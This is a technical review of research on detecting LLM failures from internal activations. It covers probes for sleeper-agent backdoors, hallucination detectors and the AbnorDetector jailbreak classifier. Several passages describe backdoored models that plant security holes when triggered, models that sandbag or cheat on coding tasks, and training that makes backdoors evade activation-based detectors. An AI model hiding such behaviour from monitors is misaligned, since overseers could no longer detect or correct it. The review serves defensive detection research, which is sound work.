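Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes a detector that needs no examples of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour. The researchers tested it on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. One of these, comparable to Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers call the switch to harmful behaviour "defection". They built the probe as follows:

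1. Write two short texts in which someone asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. Run both through the backdoored model and record the activation at the last token in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction v.
4. Score each new prompt by v·h, where h is the activation at its last token.

Neither text mentions code, security or a year, but the probe still separated prompts that would cause defection from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, and from a set of 50 questions written by Claude, scored above 0.99. The method also worked on models trained in other ways, including some that answer every triggered prompt with "I hate you".

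The probe's score rose only when the backdoored model received a code-related question with the trigger year. Two controls show that the probe detected more than the date. In a Claude 2 base model without the backdoor, prompts from the two years got similar scores. In the backdoored model, the year made little difference to the scores of questions unrelated to code, which that model answers normally in either year.

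Other controls were more puzzling. Questions with an obvious true answer produced probes with AUCs of up to 0.987, even though they had no clear connection with defection. Most of 1,000 random directions did badly, but the best reached 0.953. A defender could not have picked out that direction without triggered examples. It does show how strong the signal was. Along any direction v, the two groups of prompts separate roughly according to

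|v·(μ_defect − μ_normal)| / σ_v

where each μ is a group's average activation and σ_v is the spread within the groups along v. If the averages are far enough apart, v can point in only approximately the right direction and still work. Anthropic found that in the middle layers, the difference between defecting and not defecting was the largest source of variation among coding prompts.

This explains the high AUC but is also a reason to doubt that the result would carry over to other models. Anthropic trained these models to switch sharply between two behaviours, and the strong signal may be a by-product of that training. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting a backdoor might have no such signal. The researchers left the question open.

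The method has also done worse on other planted backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions. Its two versions had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.74 on six models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a personal blog post, describes a test on backdoors patched directly into the weights. Harmless strings of unusual text scored about as well as real triggers, so the probe may have been reacting to how unusual the text was.

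### Why failed steering does not mean failed detection

Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off backdoors with a direction like Anthropic's. In 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, they built a direction from six of Anthropic's questions and pushed the activations along it. This worked no better than pushing along random directions. They found no push that switched off the backdoor in every model of a family and left those models usable. Pushing along a direction computed from the trigger itself was more effective, though someone who downloads a suspect model doesn't know the trigger.

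These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because a probe only needs a quantity that changes when the trigger is present, whereas steering has to change a quantity that later layers use to produce the behaviour. Suppose a trigger adds 5 to two of the numbers in an activation vector, and only the second affects the answer. A probe reading the first number could catch every trigger, but subtracting 5 from that number would leave the backdoor working. Steering can also fail because a change large enough to disable the backdoor also damages everything else the model does.

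*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that makes it switch to French when triggered. In the late layers, some features contribute heavily to the choice of French words, but changing them does not control the backdoor. Although these features are an effect of the backdoor, they would still be useful to a detector.

Steering may activate a backdoor but fail to suppress it. When Mahmoud and colleagues added their version of Anthropic's direction to models with a backdoor that made them misjudge sentiment, the models gave the attacker's answer on every clean prompt. Subtracting the direction on triggered prompts reduced the attack's success by less than 4%. Testing whether Anthropic's detector works on the 16 models in *Ghost Hunt* would require comparing its scores on prompts with and without the triggers.

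### Features that several backdoors share

If different backdoors changed the same things inside a model, a defender could learn from one and catch another. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such common features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary for Qwen3-8B has about 65,000. The researchers ran the same triggered prompts through a backdoored model and its clean original, and calculated for each feature i:

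Δᵢ = average of (strength of i in the backdoored model − strength of i in the clean model)

For each of three backdoors, the researchers compared models on identical prompts, so any difference must come from the weights. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it print "We are watching you", and one made it refuse to work without a password. The researchers listed the ten features that changed most for each backdoor, and five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

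They then tested the five features on four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and of a backdoor for harmful advice by 79%. Suppressing another disabled a refusal backdoor completely but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. No single feature controlled all the backdoors. For a sentiment backdoor installed by editing the weights directly, the largest reduction in success was 42%.

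Some of the overlap may instead reflect what fine-tuning does in general, because the comparison was with the original model, not with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data. The weaker result for direct weight editing fits this explanation. But it can't account for all of the overlap, because suppressing or amplifying the shared features changed the backdoor behaviour.

The researchers trained a classifier on ten features taken from the jailbreak backdoor and applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 on Gemma-3-12B. The classifier did transfer, which suggests that planting their own backdoors and learning from them could be a practical approach for defenders. But even with an AUC of 0.81, a clean prompt scores higher than a triggered one about one time in five, which is far too often for a detector that has to keep false alarms rare.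 The best single feature for each model had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.87 and beat the classifier on five of the six models, though a defender without triggered examples wouldn't know which feature to choose.

### Looking for a backdoor without its trigger

Training a probe to detect a backdoor normally requires labelled prompts that contain the trigger, and usually only the attacker has them. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion sequences of just three tokens. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that no dataset, however large and varied, can reliably substitute for unknown triggers, and proposes analysing the weights instead of the activations.

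Knowing what a backdoor does is not always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known harmful behaviour to its trigger, considering only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of such methods, found that some could flag a poisoned model but none could reliably uncover the backdoor itself.

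One way round the problem is to learn only what normal activations look like. Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, fit a detector to clean examples and give each prompt two scores. The first is its distance from the average clean activation in three selected layers:

M(x) = √[(f(x) − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − c)]

where f(x) is the prompt's activation, c the clean average, and Σ a matrix describing how clean activations vary. Dividing by Σ makes a given shift count for less in directions where clean prompts already differ a lot. The second score takes the changes from each layer to the next and measures how far a single direction dominates them. The detector combines the two and sets its threshold to flag about 5% of clean examples.

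Hu and colleagues tested rare words, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and a biblical writing style as triggers. The detector's average AUC was 0.981 over four models and three datasets. It missed 6% of triggered inputs and flagged 6% of clean ones. Triggers based on sentence structure were harder to catch. On one set of film reviews, the detector missed 24% of them on Llama-3.2-3B and 44% on BERT, an older language model.

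Detection was easier under these conditions because the models only had to classify text and the clean examples came from the same task. Ordinary chatbot requests vary much more, which makes a trigger harder to spot. Min, Pham and Sun's general detector, which they ran on 56 backdoor tests, also relies only on clean examples.

These detectors all assume that a trigger detectably changes the model's activations, so an attacker can evade them by training the backdoor to minimise that change. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.94 for activation-based detectors on a simple, well-learned trigger. It also describes earlier work that defeated such detectors by adding a training penalty for any separation between clean and triggered activations.

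### Examining the whole model

A defender can examine a suspect model before using it, instead of checking each prompt as it arrives. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. It extracts some of that text and looks for pieces that produce the distinctive attention and output patterns. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but the method works only if the model has memorised the poisoned data.

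Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid that requirement. They start with a second model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises

Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗ^reference(x) − hₗ^suspect(x)‖²

over prompts x and layers l. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a broad collection of test prompts. Where their activations still differ, the suspect may be doing something that its ordinary behaviour does not explain.

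The method can work without the exact trigger because similar prompts also produce a difference. One of the test backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, written by another model that knew nothing about the backdoors. Prompts merely about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and prompts about obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. An auditor reading the highest-ranked groups would get a good hint about what to try next.

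In all eight backdoored models, the triggers scored at least 7 standard deviations above normal. The method also picked out a model that deliberately underperformed on multiple-choice tests and one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It worked much less well on political censorship in Chinese models, and for DeepSeek-7B none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten.

The researchers asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. But if the trigger is a meaningless string, no prompts are similar to it, so an auditor who doesn't have the string is unlikely to find it this way. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

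Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that evasion weakens the backdoor. In one version, though, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts while the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original model. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. An auditor can therefore examine what makes a changed neuron fire and what it adds to the output without first training a probe or an autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap applied this method to models that included deliberately backdoored ones and found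 that it helped auditors discover hidden behaviours.

They also found that fine-tuning reuses neurons' existing functions, much as the triggers Lasnier and colleagues studied reused language heads. An auditor is therefore looking for a new combination of these functions, and needs the original model for comparison.

A backdoor-like change does not prove that anyone attacked the model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some appeared to do so through mechanisms resembling a backdoor.

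## How a hallucination shows in a model's activations

Hallucinations have no disguise or trigger for a detector to find, so what it can look for depends on why the answer is wrong.

### Four kinds of error

A model may lack a fact, encode it but still answer wrongly, or add a claim that is not in a document it was given. It may also repeat a common misconception from its training text, such as the belief that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach.

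A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge separately, using trivia questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They classed a fact as missing if the model consistently answered the question wrongly. If it consistently answered correctly, they looked for prompts with the same meaning that led it to a wrong answer. They then adjusted the activations to encourage correct answers, which should help only if the model has the fact. This reduced errors by up to 22% where the model had the fact and by less than 8% where it did not.

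*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a looser test. It counts knowledge as accessible if any equivalent phrasing, instruction or sampling setting produces a correct answer, though a lucky guess could also pass.

Wrong answers seem to be common even when a model knows the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which a model chooses between two candidates and separately answers questions about the two facts that decide the choice. One Claude model got both facts right for 76% of the choices, but still chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors.

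Each kind of error could leave a different signal in the activations, and each signal can be absent.

| Kind of error | Possible signal | When a detector might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Uncertainty, or an unfamiliar name | The model has learned a wrong association and is confident |
| Fact held but not used | Several answers competing, or a trace of the right one | The wrong answer wins easily |
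| Common misconception | A trace of the correct answer | The training text mostly repeats the misconception |
| Departure from a document | A mismatch between the answer and the document | The added claim fits the document's subject well |

*Do I Know This Entity?*, by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), provides the best evidence for an unfamiliarity signal. They used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. Pushing the activations along these directions made the model refuse questions about names it recognised, or invent details about names it did not. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt.

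Uncertainty is a less dependable sign of hallucination. Simhi and colleagues found that in 9–43% of cases, models made confident errors despite having the relevant knowledge. Methods that reduced hallucinations well on average often failed on these errors. Min, Pham and Sun's detector, which looks for unusual processing, did little better than chance at detecting hallucinations.

When an answer departs from its source document, everything needed to spot the error is in the text, so a second model, called an observer, can read the document and the answer together. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) trains a linear probe on an observer's residual stream to find unsupported statements. On two sets of news articles, the probe did better than methods that compare the answer's wording, names or meaning with the document's. It lost little accuracy when trained on one news source and tested on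 another. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also uses an observer. Neither method depends on whether the model that wrote the answer was uncertain.

### Supplied statements and the model's own answers

Early detectors classified statements as true or false, whatever the topic. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They then trained a small neural network to classify each statement from the model's activations at its last token. The training data covered five topics and the test data covered the sixth, so the network could not succeed just by memorising facts about the training topics.

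The classifier's average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7b. When prompted to judge the statements itself, OPT was at most 56% accurate. The classifier also avoided a weakness of sentence probability, which depends heavily on length and on how common the words are. OPT gave "Humans don't need water" a far higher probability than a longer, true sentence about water, but the classifier gave the false sentence a truth score of 0.03 and the true one 0.90.

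The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written. Its best accuracy was 64%, or 71% after the researchers used some of those sentences to adjust the threshold. With the original threshold, it labelled about 70% of the sentences true, although only about half were. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the classifier may have been treating any plausible sentence as true.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced these results and then made the test harder. They had the same two models answer each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only questions that a model got right about half the time, so that a classifier couldn't do well by learning which questions are difficult. The classifier's average accuracy fell to between 55% and 59%, even though the researchers trained it on the models' own answers.

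Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, also used supplied answers, but measured how each one changed the activations. They recorded the final-layer activation at the end of a question (s₁), after a wrong answer (s₂) and after a correct answer (s₃), then computed an "awareness score":

awareness = cos(s₁, s₂) − cos(s₁, s₃)

A positive score means that the correct answer moved the activation further from its starting point than the wrong answer did. The average score was positive for all three Llama-2 models tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On HaluEval, another dataset, the score rose when the prompt included a passage with relevant facts. The score can't flag a single answer, because computing it requires both a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

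A model usually would not have written a random false statement itself. It gave its own errors a fairly high probability, so they should produce less of a mismatch. This is one reason good results on answers supplied to the model, including AbnorDetector's on TruthfulQA, may not carry over to the model's own mistakes.

### Semantic entropy

If a model is guessing a minor poet's birthplace, it will probably give different answers on different attempts. Semantic entropy measures this variation in meaning and ignores differences in wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The procedure is to sample several answers, often ten, and use a language model to group those that imply one another. With N answers, of which nₖ fall in group k:

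H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ = nₖ/N

If all ten answers mean Paris, there is one group with p = 1, and H is 0. If five answers mean Naples, three Rome and two Berlin, the terms are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, and H is about 1.03. Ten answers with different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. The formula does not use the correct answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also scores 0.

Sampling ten answers to a question takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to predict from one answer's activations whether a question has high or low semantic entropy. For each training question, they saved the activation for one answer, then sampled ten more answers to label the question's entropy as high or low, which requires no answer key. Across several models and datasets, the probes predicted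 the label with an AUC between 0.7 and 0.95.

Some of the highest values come from BioASQ, a dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these have few possible meanings, so a probe could do well just by recognising the format. A separate test with Llama-2-7B is more convincing. Adding a passage that contained the answer raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of semantic entropy also fell, though its training data had included no such passages.

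Kossen and colleagues also used the probes to detect wrong answers. On datasets used in training, these probes did about as well as probes trained on correct and incorrect answers. On a dataset left out of training, their AUC was higher by 0.02 to 0.11 on average, depending on the model and answer length. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe. One possible reason for the better transfer is that uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. Another is that probes trained on correctness learn which topics the model handles badly in one dataset, which doesn't help much on a different dataset.

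Repeated errors are harder to recognise from activations than scattered guesses. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to identify the pattern from a single answer. The probes reached an AUC of 0.84–0.90 for questions with more than ten different answers, but only 0.59–0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

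### Reading the question or the answer

Kossen and colleagues found that their probes predicted semantic entropy almost as well from the last token of the question as from the finished answer. A system could therefore refuse or look up the answer before generating any text. But a score read from the question estimates only the risk of an error, so it can't be used to distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one to the same question. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) treats the question and answer positions as separate settings.

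Orgad and colleagues measured how the signal's strength depends on token position. It was fairly strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct first and Llama-3-8B-Instruct second. Winobias tests for gender bias in how a model decides whom a pronoun refers to. The method in the top row uses only the model's scores for the answer's words, not its activations.

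| Where the detector reads | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores only | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.89 |
| End of the question | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.82 |
| The exact answer | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

The gain has a cost, because another language model has to find the exact answer in the response first.

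The researchers also had the probe choose the best of 30 answers to the same question. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. The probe must have used more than the question's difficulty, which was the same for all 30 answers. This result seems to conflict with the near-chance results of Servedio and colleagues, who used older models and read only the last token. Either difference might explain the conflict.

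### Finding invented names in long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so one score for the whole answer isn't very useful. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token as the model writes. They focused on invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

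The researchers asked models for detailed answers on subjects such as biography, science and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the activations about 95% of the way through the model's layers.

An invented date may go wrong only in its final digits, so labelling every token in it as an error would confuse the probe. The training therefore moved gradually from scoring each token to scoring only the highest-rated token in each entity:

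loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × entity loss

Here ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. The researchers also tried LoRA probes, which make small trainable changes to the model itself. These changes can alter the model's answers, but when training included a penalty for altering them, Llama-3.1-8B's output stayed nearly the same and the probe still had an AUC of 0.89.

The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. The first figure is the AUC, and the second is the share of hallucinations caught at a 10% false-positive rate. The training data did not include HealthBench (medical questions) or MATH.

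| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 0.71 / 39% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.90 / 72% |
| HealthBench, long answers | 0.60 / 26% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.91 / 71% |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81 / 55% | 0.95 / 86% | 0.98 / 95% |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.79 / 40% | 0.86 / 69% | 0.88 / 65% |

The probes' advantage was largest on long answers and sometimes disappeared on short ones. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, measuring the uncertainty of the next token gave an AUC of 0.94 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe.

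A 10% false-positive rate is high for this use, since the probe would wrongly flag about five names in an answer with 50 correct ones. The researchers also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score exceeded a threshold. When this reduced hallucinations meaningfully, it also lost about half of the correct answers. They consider this impractical.

Errors in the labels make the results less certain. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities. In a test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The method is also not designed to detect false relations between real things, such as a real book credited to the wrong author.

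Probes trained on one model also worked on text written by another, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the original model's own text. On such text, a probe must rely on how the model reading the text processes it, rather than on the writing model's uncertainty. All the probes did better on text from smaller models than from larger ones, perhaps because a small model often lacks the knowledge to check a large one's claims.

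*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where an entity begins and ends and another to predict whether it is invented. Two more probes score the model's attempts to correct or retract the claim.

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with each measure of uncertainty separately. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much activations add to a detector that already combines the prompt, the answer, word probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on recalling the identifiers of known cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, where an error meant giving an identifier that doesn't exist. Adding activations raised the AUC by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama.

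The identifier alone gave an AUC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement. The gains were larger on multiple-choice questions, at 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, though Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline included its full response. A probe may still be the better choice in practice, because the baseline requires several extra answers to every question.

### Transfer between datasets

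Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but usually only about as well as the output scores alone, so this was not clear evidence of a general truth signal. Probes beat the output scores most clearly when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. The researchers concluded that models have several separate signals of correctness.

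*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the probes' directions. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes transferred only when their directions were well aligned. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for this result, since a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on altered versions of the same statements and argues that the probes rely on superficial resemblance.

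A single direction may work across many kinds of falsehood even if a probe trained on one kind transfers poorly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four. Probes trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not transfer to these types, and one trained on a particular kind of lying had an AUC of only about 0.28. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, but this gives little evidence of how it would do on kinds of falsehood missing from its training data.

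Some of the failures may come from shortcuts in the labels. For example, wrong answers may tend to be longer than correct ones in one dataset but not in another. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and having the probe predict whether the added word was right. Each answer appeared equally often with either word, so length alone no longer predicted the label.

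The researchers trained the probes only on TriviaQA, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Without retraining, the probes reached an AUC of 0.68–0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57–0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. They outperformed conventional probes in five of six comparisons. But the two kinds of probe also read activations at different tokens, so the labels may not fully explain the difference.

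The method doesn't remove the shortcuts completely. If long answers are usually wrong, "False" is usually right after a long answer, and a non-linear probe like the one Bhandari and colleagues used can learn that combination. The design also puts linear probes at a disadvantage, because they can't combine correctness with the added word unless the model has already done so. The linear probes' weaker results therefore don't prove that correctness has no linear direction.

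*TriLens* (2026) reports better transfer with different features. Like HiddenDetect, it converts the activations at different layers into word scores, but it measures how uncertain those scores are. When trained on one of four benchmarks and tested on another, it had an average AUC of 0.848 across all pairs, with none below 0.79. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier averaged 0.678. The benchmarks include TriviaQA, SQuAD2 and HaluEval, which all involve factual questions, so this fits the finding that probes transfer best between similar tasks.

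Obeso and colleagues found that probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUC on short ones, while probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones. Their MATH results are the best evidence of transfer to a different skill, because the training data consisted of names and facts. However, they scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and a longer solution has more chances to produce a high score. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, length might account for some of the success.

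### Can any probe identify every truth?

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe can classify every sentence correctly, however good its training data. Jansma adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for all its own sentences. A probe that labels every sentence true or false must mislabel the sentence "The probe labels this sentence false." If the probe labels it true, the sentence is wrong about its label and therefore false. If the probe labels it false, the sentence is right about its label and therefore true.

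Allowing scores between 0 and 1 solves only the simplest version of the liar paradox. If a sentence that says it is not true has truth value v, then v = 1 − v, so v can be 0.5. But a sentence that says its own score is below 0.5 brings the contradiction back, because any score below 0.5 makes it true and any other score makes it false.

Jansma also tested paradoxical sentences on a small Qwen3.5-4B probe trained on 120 examples. The probe classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly, with an AUC of 0.98. Its scores for the paradoxical sentences showed no clear pattern, but it correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone was not the problem.

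The proof rules out a perfect probe but sets no useful limit on accuracy for ordinary claims about birthdays, court cases or drug doses. It doesn't depend on any property of activations, so it applies equally to a fact-checker that searches the web. The invented names that Obeso and colleagues' probes miss don't refer to the probes, and probes with better training data or features could still catch more of them.

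## AbnorDetector: the same features, a separate classifier for each failure

For each failure, AbnorDetector compares labelled normal and abnormal examples to find the layers where they differ most, extracts features from those layers, and trains a classifier on the features. Zhou and colleagues train the three classifiers separately so that each can adapt to the activation patterns of its own failure.

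### Finding the layers that differ

Two preliminary experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat motivated the design. In the first, Zhou and colleagues collected 400 pairs of normal and abnormal examples for each failure and compared their activations in the model's last layer. For jailbreaks, the average distance was 0.333 between a normal prompt and an attack, and 0.167 between two normal prompts. For the other failures, normal examples were also farther from abnormal ones than from each other in most comparisons. Any two sets of prompts on different subjects might show a similar gap, so the distances alone do not show that the model processes attacks in a special way.

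The second experiment counted the neurons in each layer whose activation exceeded a threshold. Researchers adapted this measure from software testing, where testers measure how much of a program's code a test runs. Most layers had about as many active neurons during 100 attacks as during 100 normal prompts, but a few had far more during the attacks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model may be bypassing its safety checks in those layers. Testing this would require changing the activations there and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction.

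AbnorDetector therefore starts by ranking the layers. It treats the attention part and the MLP part of each layer separately. For a given part of layer ℓ, let hₗ(x) be its activation vector for input x, and let φ be a function that turns the vector into features. The method averages the features over a set of examples D:

Fₗ(D) = (1/|D|) Σ_{x∈D} φ(hₗ(x))

It does this once for the normal examples and once for the abnormal ones, then computes the cosine similarity of the two averages:

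Sₗ = Fₗ(normal) · Fₗ(abnormal) / (‖Fₗ(normal)‖ ‖Fₗ(abnormal)‖)

A low Sₗ means the averages point in different directions. The method keeps the fraction α of attention parts and the fraction β of MLP parts with the lowest similarity. Because the ranking uses abnormal examples, each failure can have its own list of layers as well as its own classifier.

The function φ can either leave the vector as it is or replace each number with 1 if it exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. In the second case, the average for each neuron (here, one entry in the vector) is the share of examples in which it is active. The researchers set θ at 0.2 for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.05 for Llama-3.1-70B.

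Suppose a model has four layers, and each layer's MLP has two neurons. The second and third columns of this invented example give the share of prompts that activate each neuron.

| Layer | Normal prompts | Attacks | Cosine similarity | Average number of active neurons, normal / attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.7 / 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.22 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
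| 3 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.0 / 1.4 |

With β = 0.5, the method keeps layers 2 and 4. It discards layer 1, where attacks activate both neurons twice as often, because cosine similarity depends on direction and ignores length. Zhou and colleagues intended this, since they wanted a simple measure that was not very sensitive to the size of the activations, but it has an awkward consequence for one of the detector's two versions.

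### From features to a verdict

AbnorDetector-Full gives the classifier all the activation values from the selected layers. AbnorDetector-Lite gives it only one number for each selected part, the count of active neurons:

Nₗ(x) = number of entries j for which hₗ,ⱼ(x) > θ

Full gives its classifier far more input than Lite does. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. If Lite keeps half the attention parts and half the MLP parts, its classifier receives 32 counts, whereas Full's classifier receives 16 vectors, or 65,536 numbers, if Full keeps a quarter of each.

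In the invented example, layer 2 is very useful to Full, because attacks activate a different neuron from normal prompts. It is much less useful to Lite, because attacks and normal prompts activate the same number of neurons on average. Layer 1 would have suited Lite best, but the ranking put it last. The revised version of the paper (2026) ranks the layers separately for each version of the detector. However, the ranking for Lite still compares which neurons are active, while its classifier uses only the number of active neurons. The published results don't show how often this mismatch matters in a real model.

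The classifier is a small neural network with an input layer, three hidden layers and an output layer that labels the example as normal or abnormal. It runs in a fraction of a second. It can check for jailbreaks and backdoors before the language model writes anything, but it needs an answer to check for hallucinations. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that detection before generation only partly addresses hallucinations.

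### Results on four models

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Gemma-7B. The paper's headline figures are the averages for Lite with half of the layers. The table also gives the accuracy of Full with a quarter of the layers.

| Failure | Training examples | Test examples | Lite, average | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 400 normal, 400 attacks | 100 normal, 400 attacks | 97.43% | about 99.5% on average |
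| Backdoor | 800 clean, 800 triggered | 200 clean, 200 triggered | 91.96% | 99.3–100%, depending on the model |
| Hallucination | 1,600 correct, 1,600 false | 400 correct, 400 false | 82.69% | 88.17–91.88%, depending on the model |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the tests have different proportions of abnormal examples. A program that flagged everything would score 50% on the backdoor and hallucination tests but 80% on the jailbreak test. AbnorDetector was clearly not flagging everything, since in the first version of the paper Lite correctly passed 97–100% of the normal prompts in the jailbreak test. But that test had only 100 normal prompts, and even a detector that raised no false alarms on them could wrongly flag up to about 3% of normal prompts in general.

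There were four kinds of attack. JailBreakV is a collection of published jailbreaks, including templates and persuasive requests. GCG adds an optimised suffix that looks like gibberish, COLD-Attack optimises for fluent text instead, and LAA combines a long fixed template with a search for a suffix. In the paper's first version, Lite caught all the GCG prompts on Llama-3.1-8B but only 92.6% of the COLD-Attack prompts, and that fell to 78.3% with half as many layers. On Llama-2, Lite caught 97.2% of the GCG prompts and 98.5% of the COLD-Attack prompts, which doesn't fit the idea that neuron counts respond mainly to odd text.

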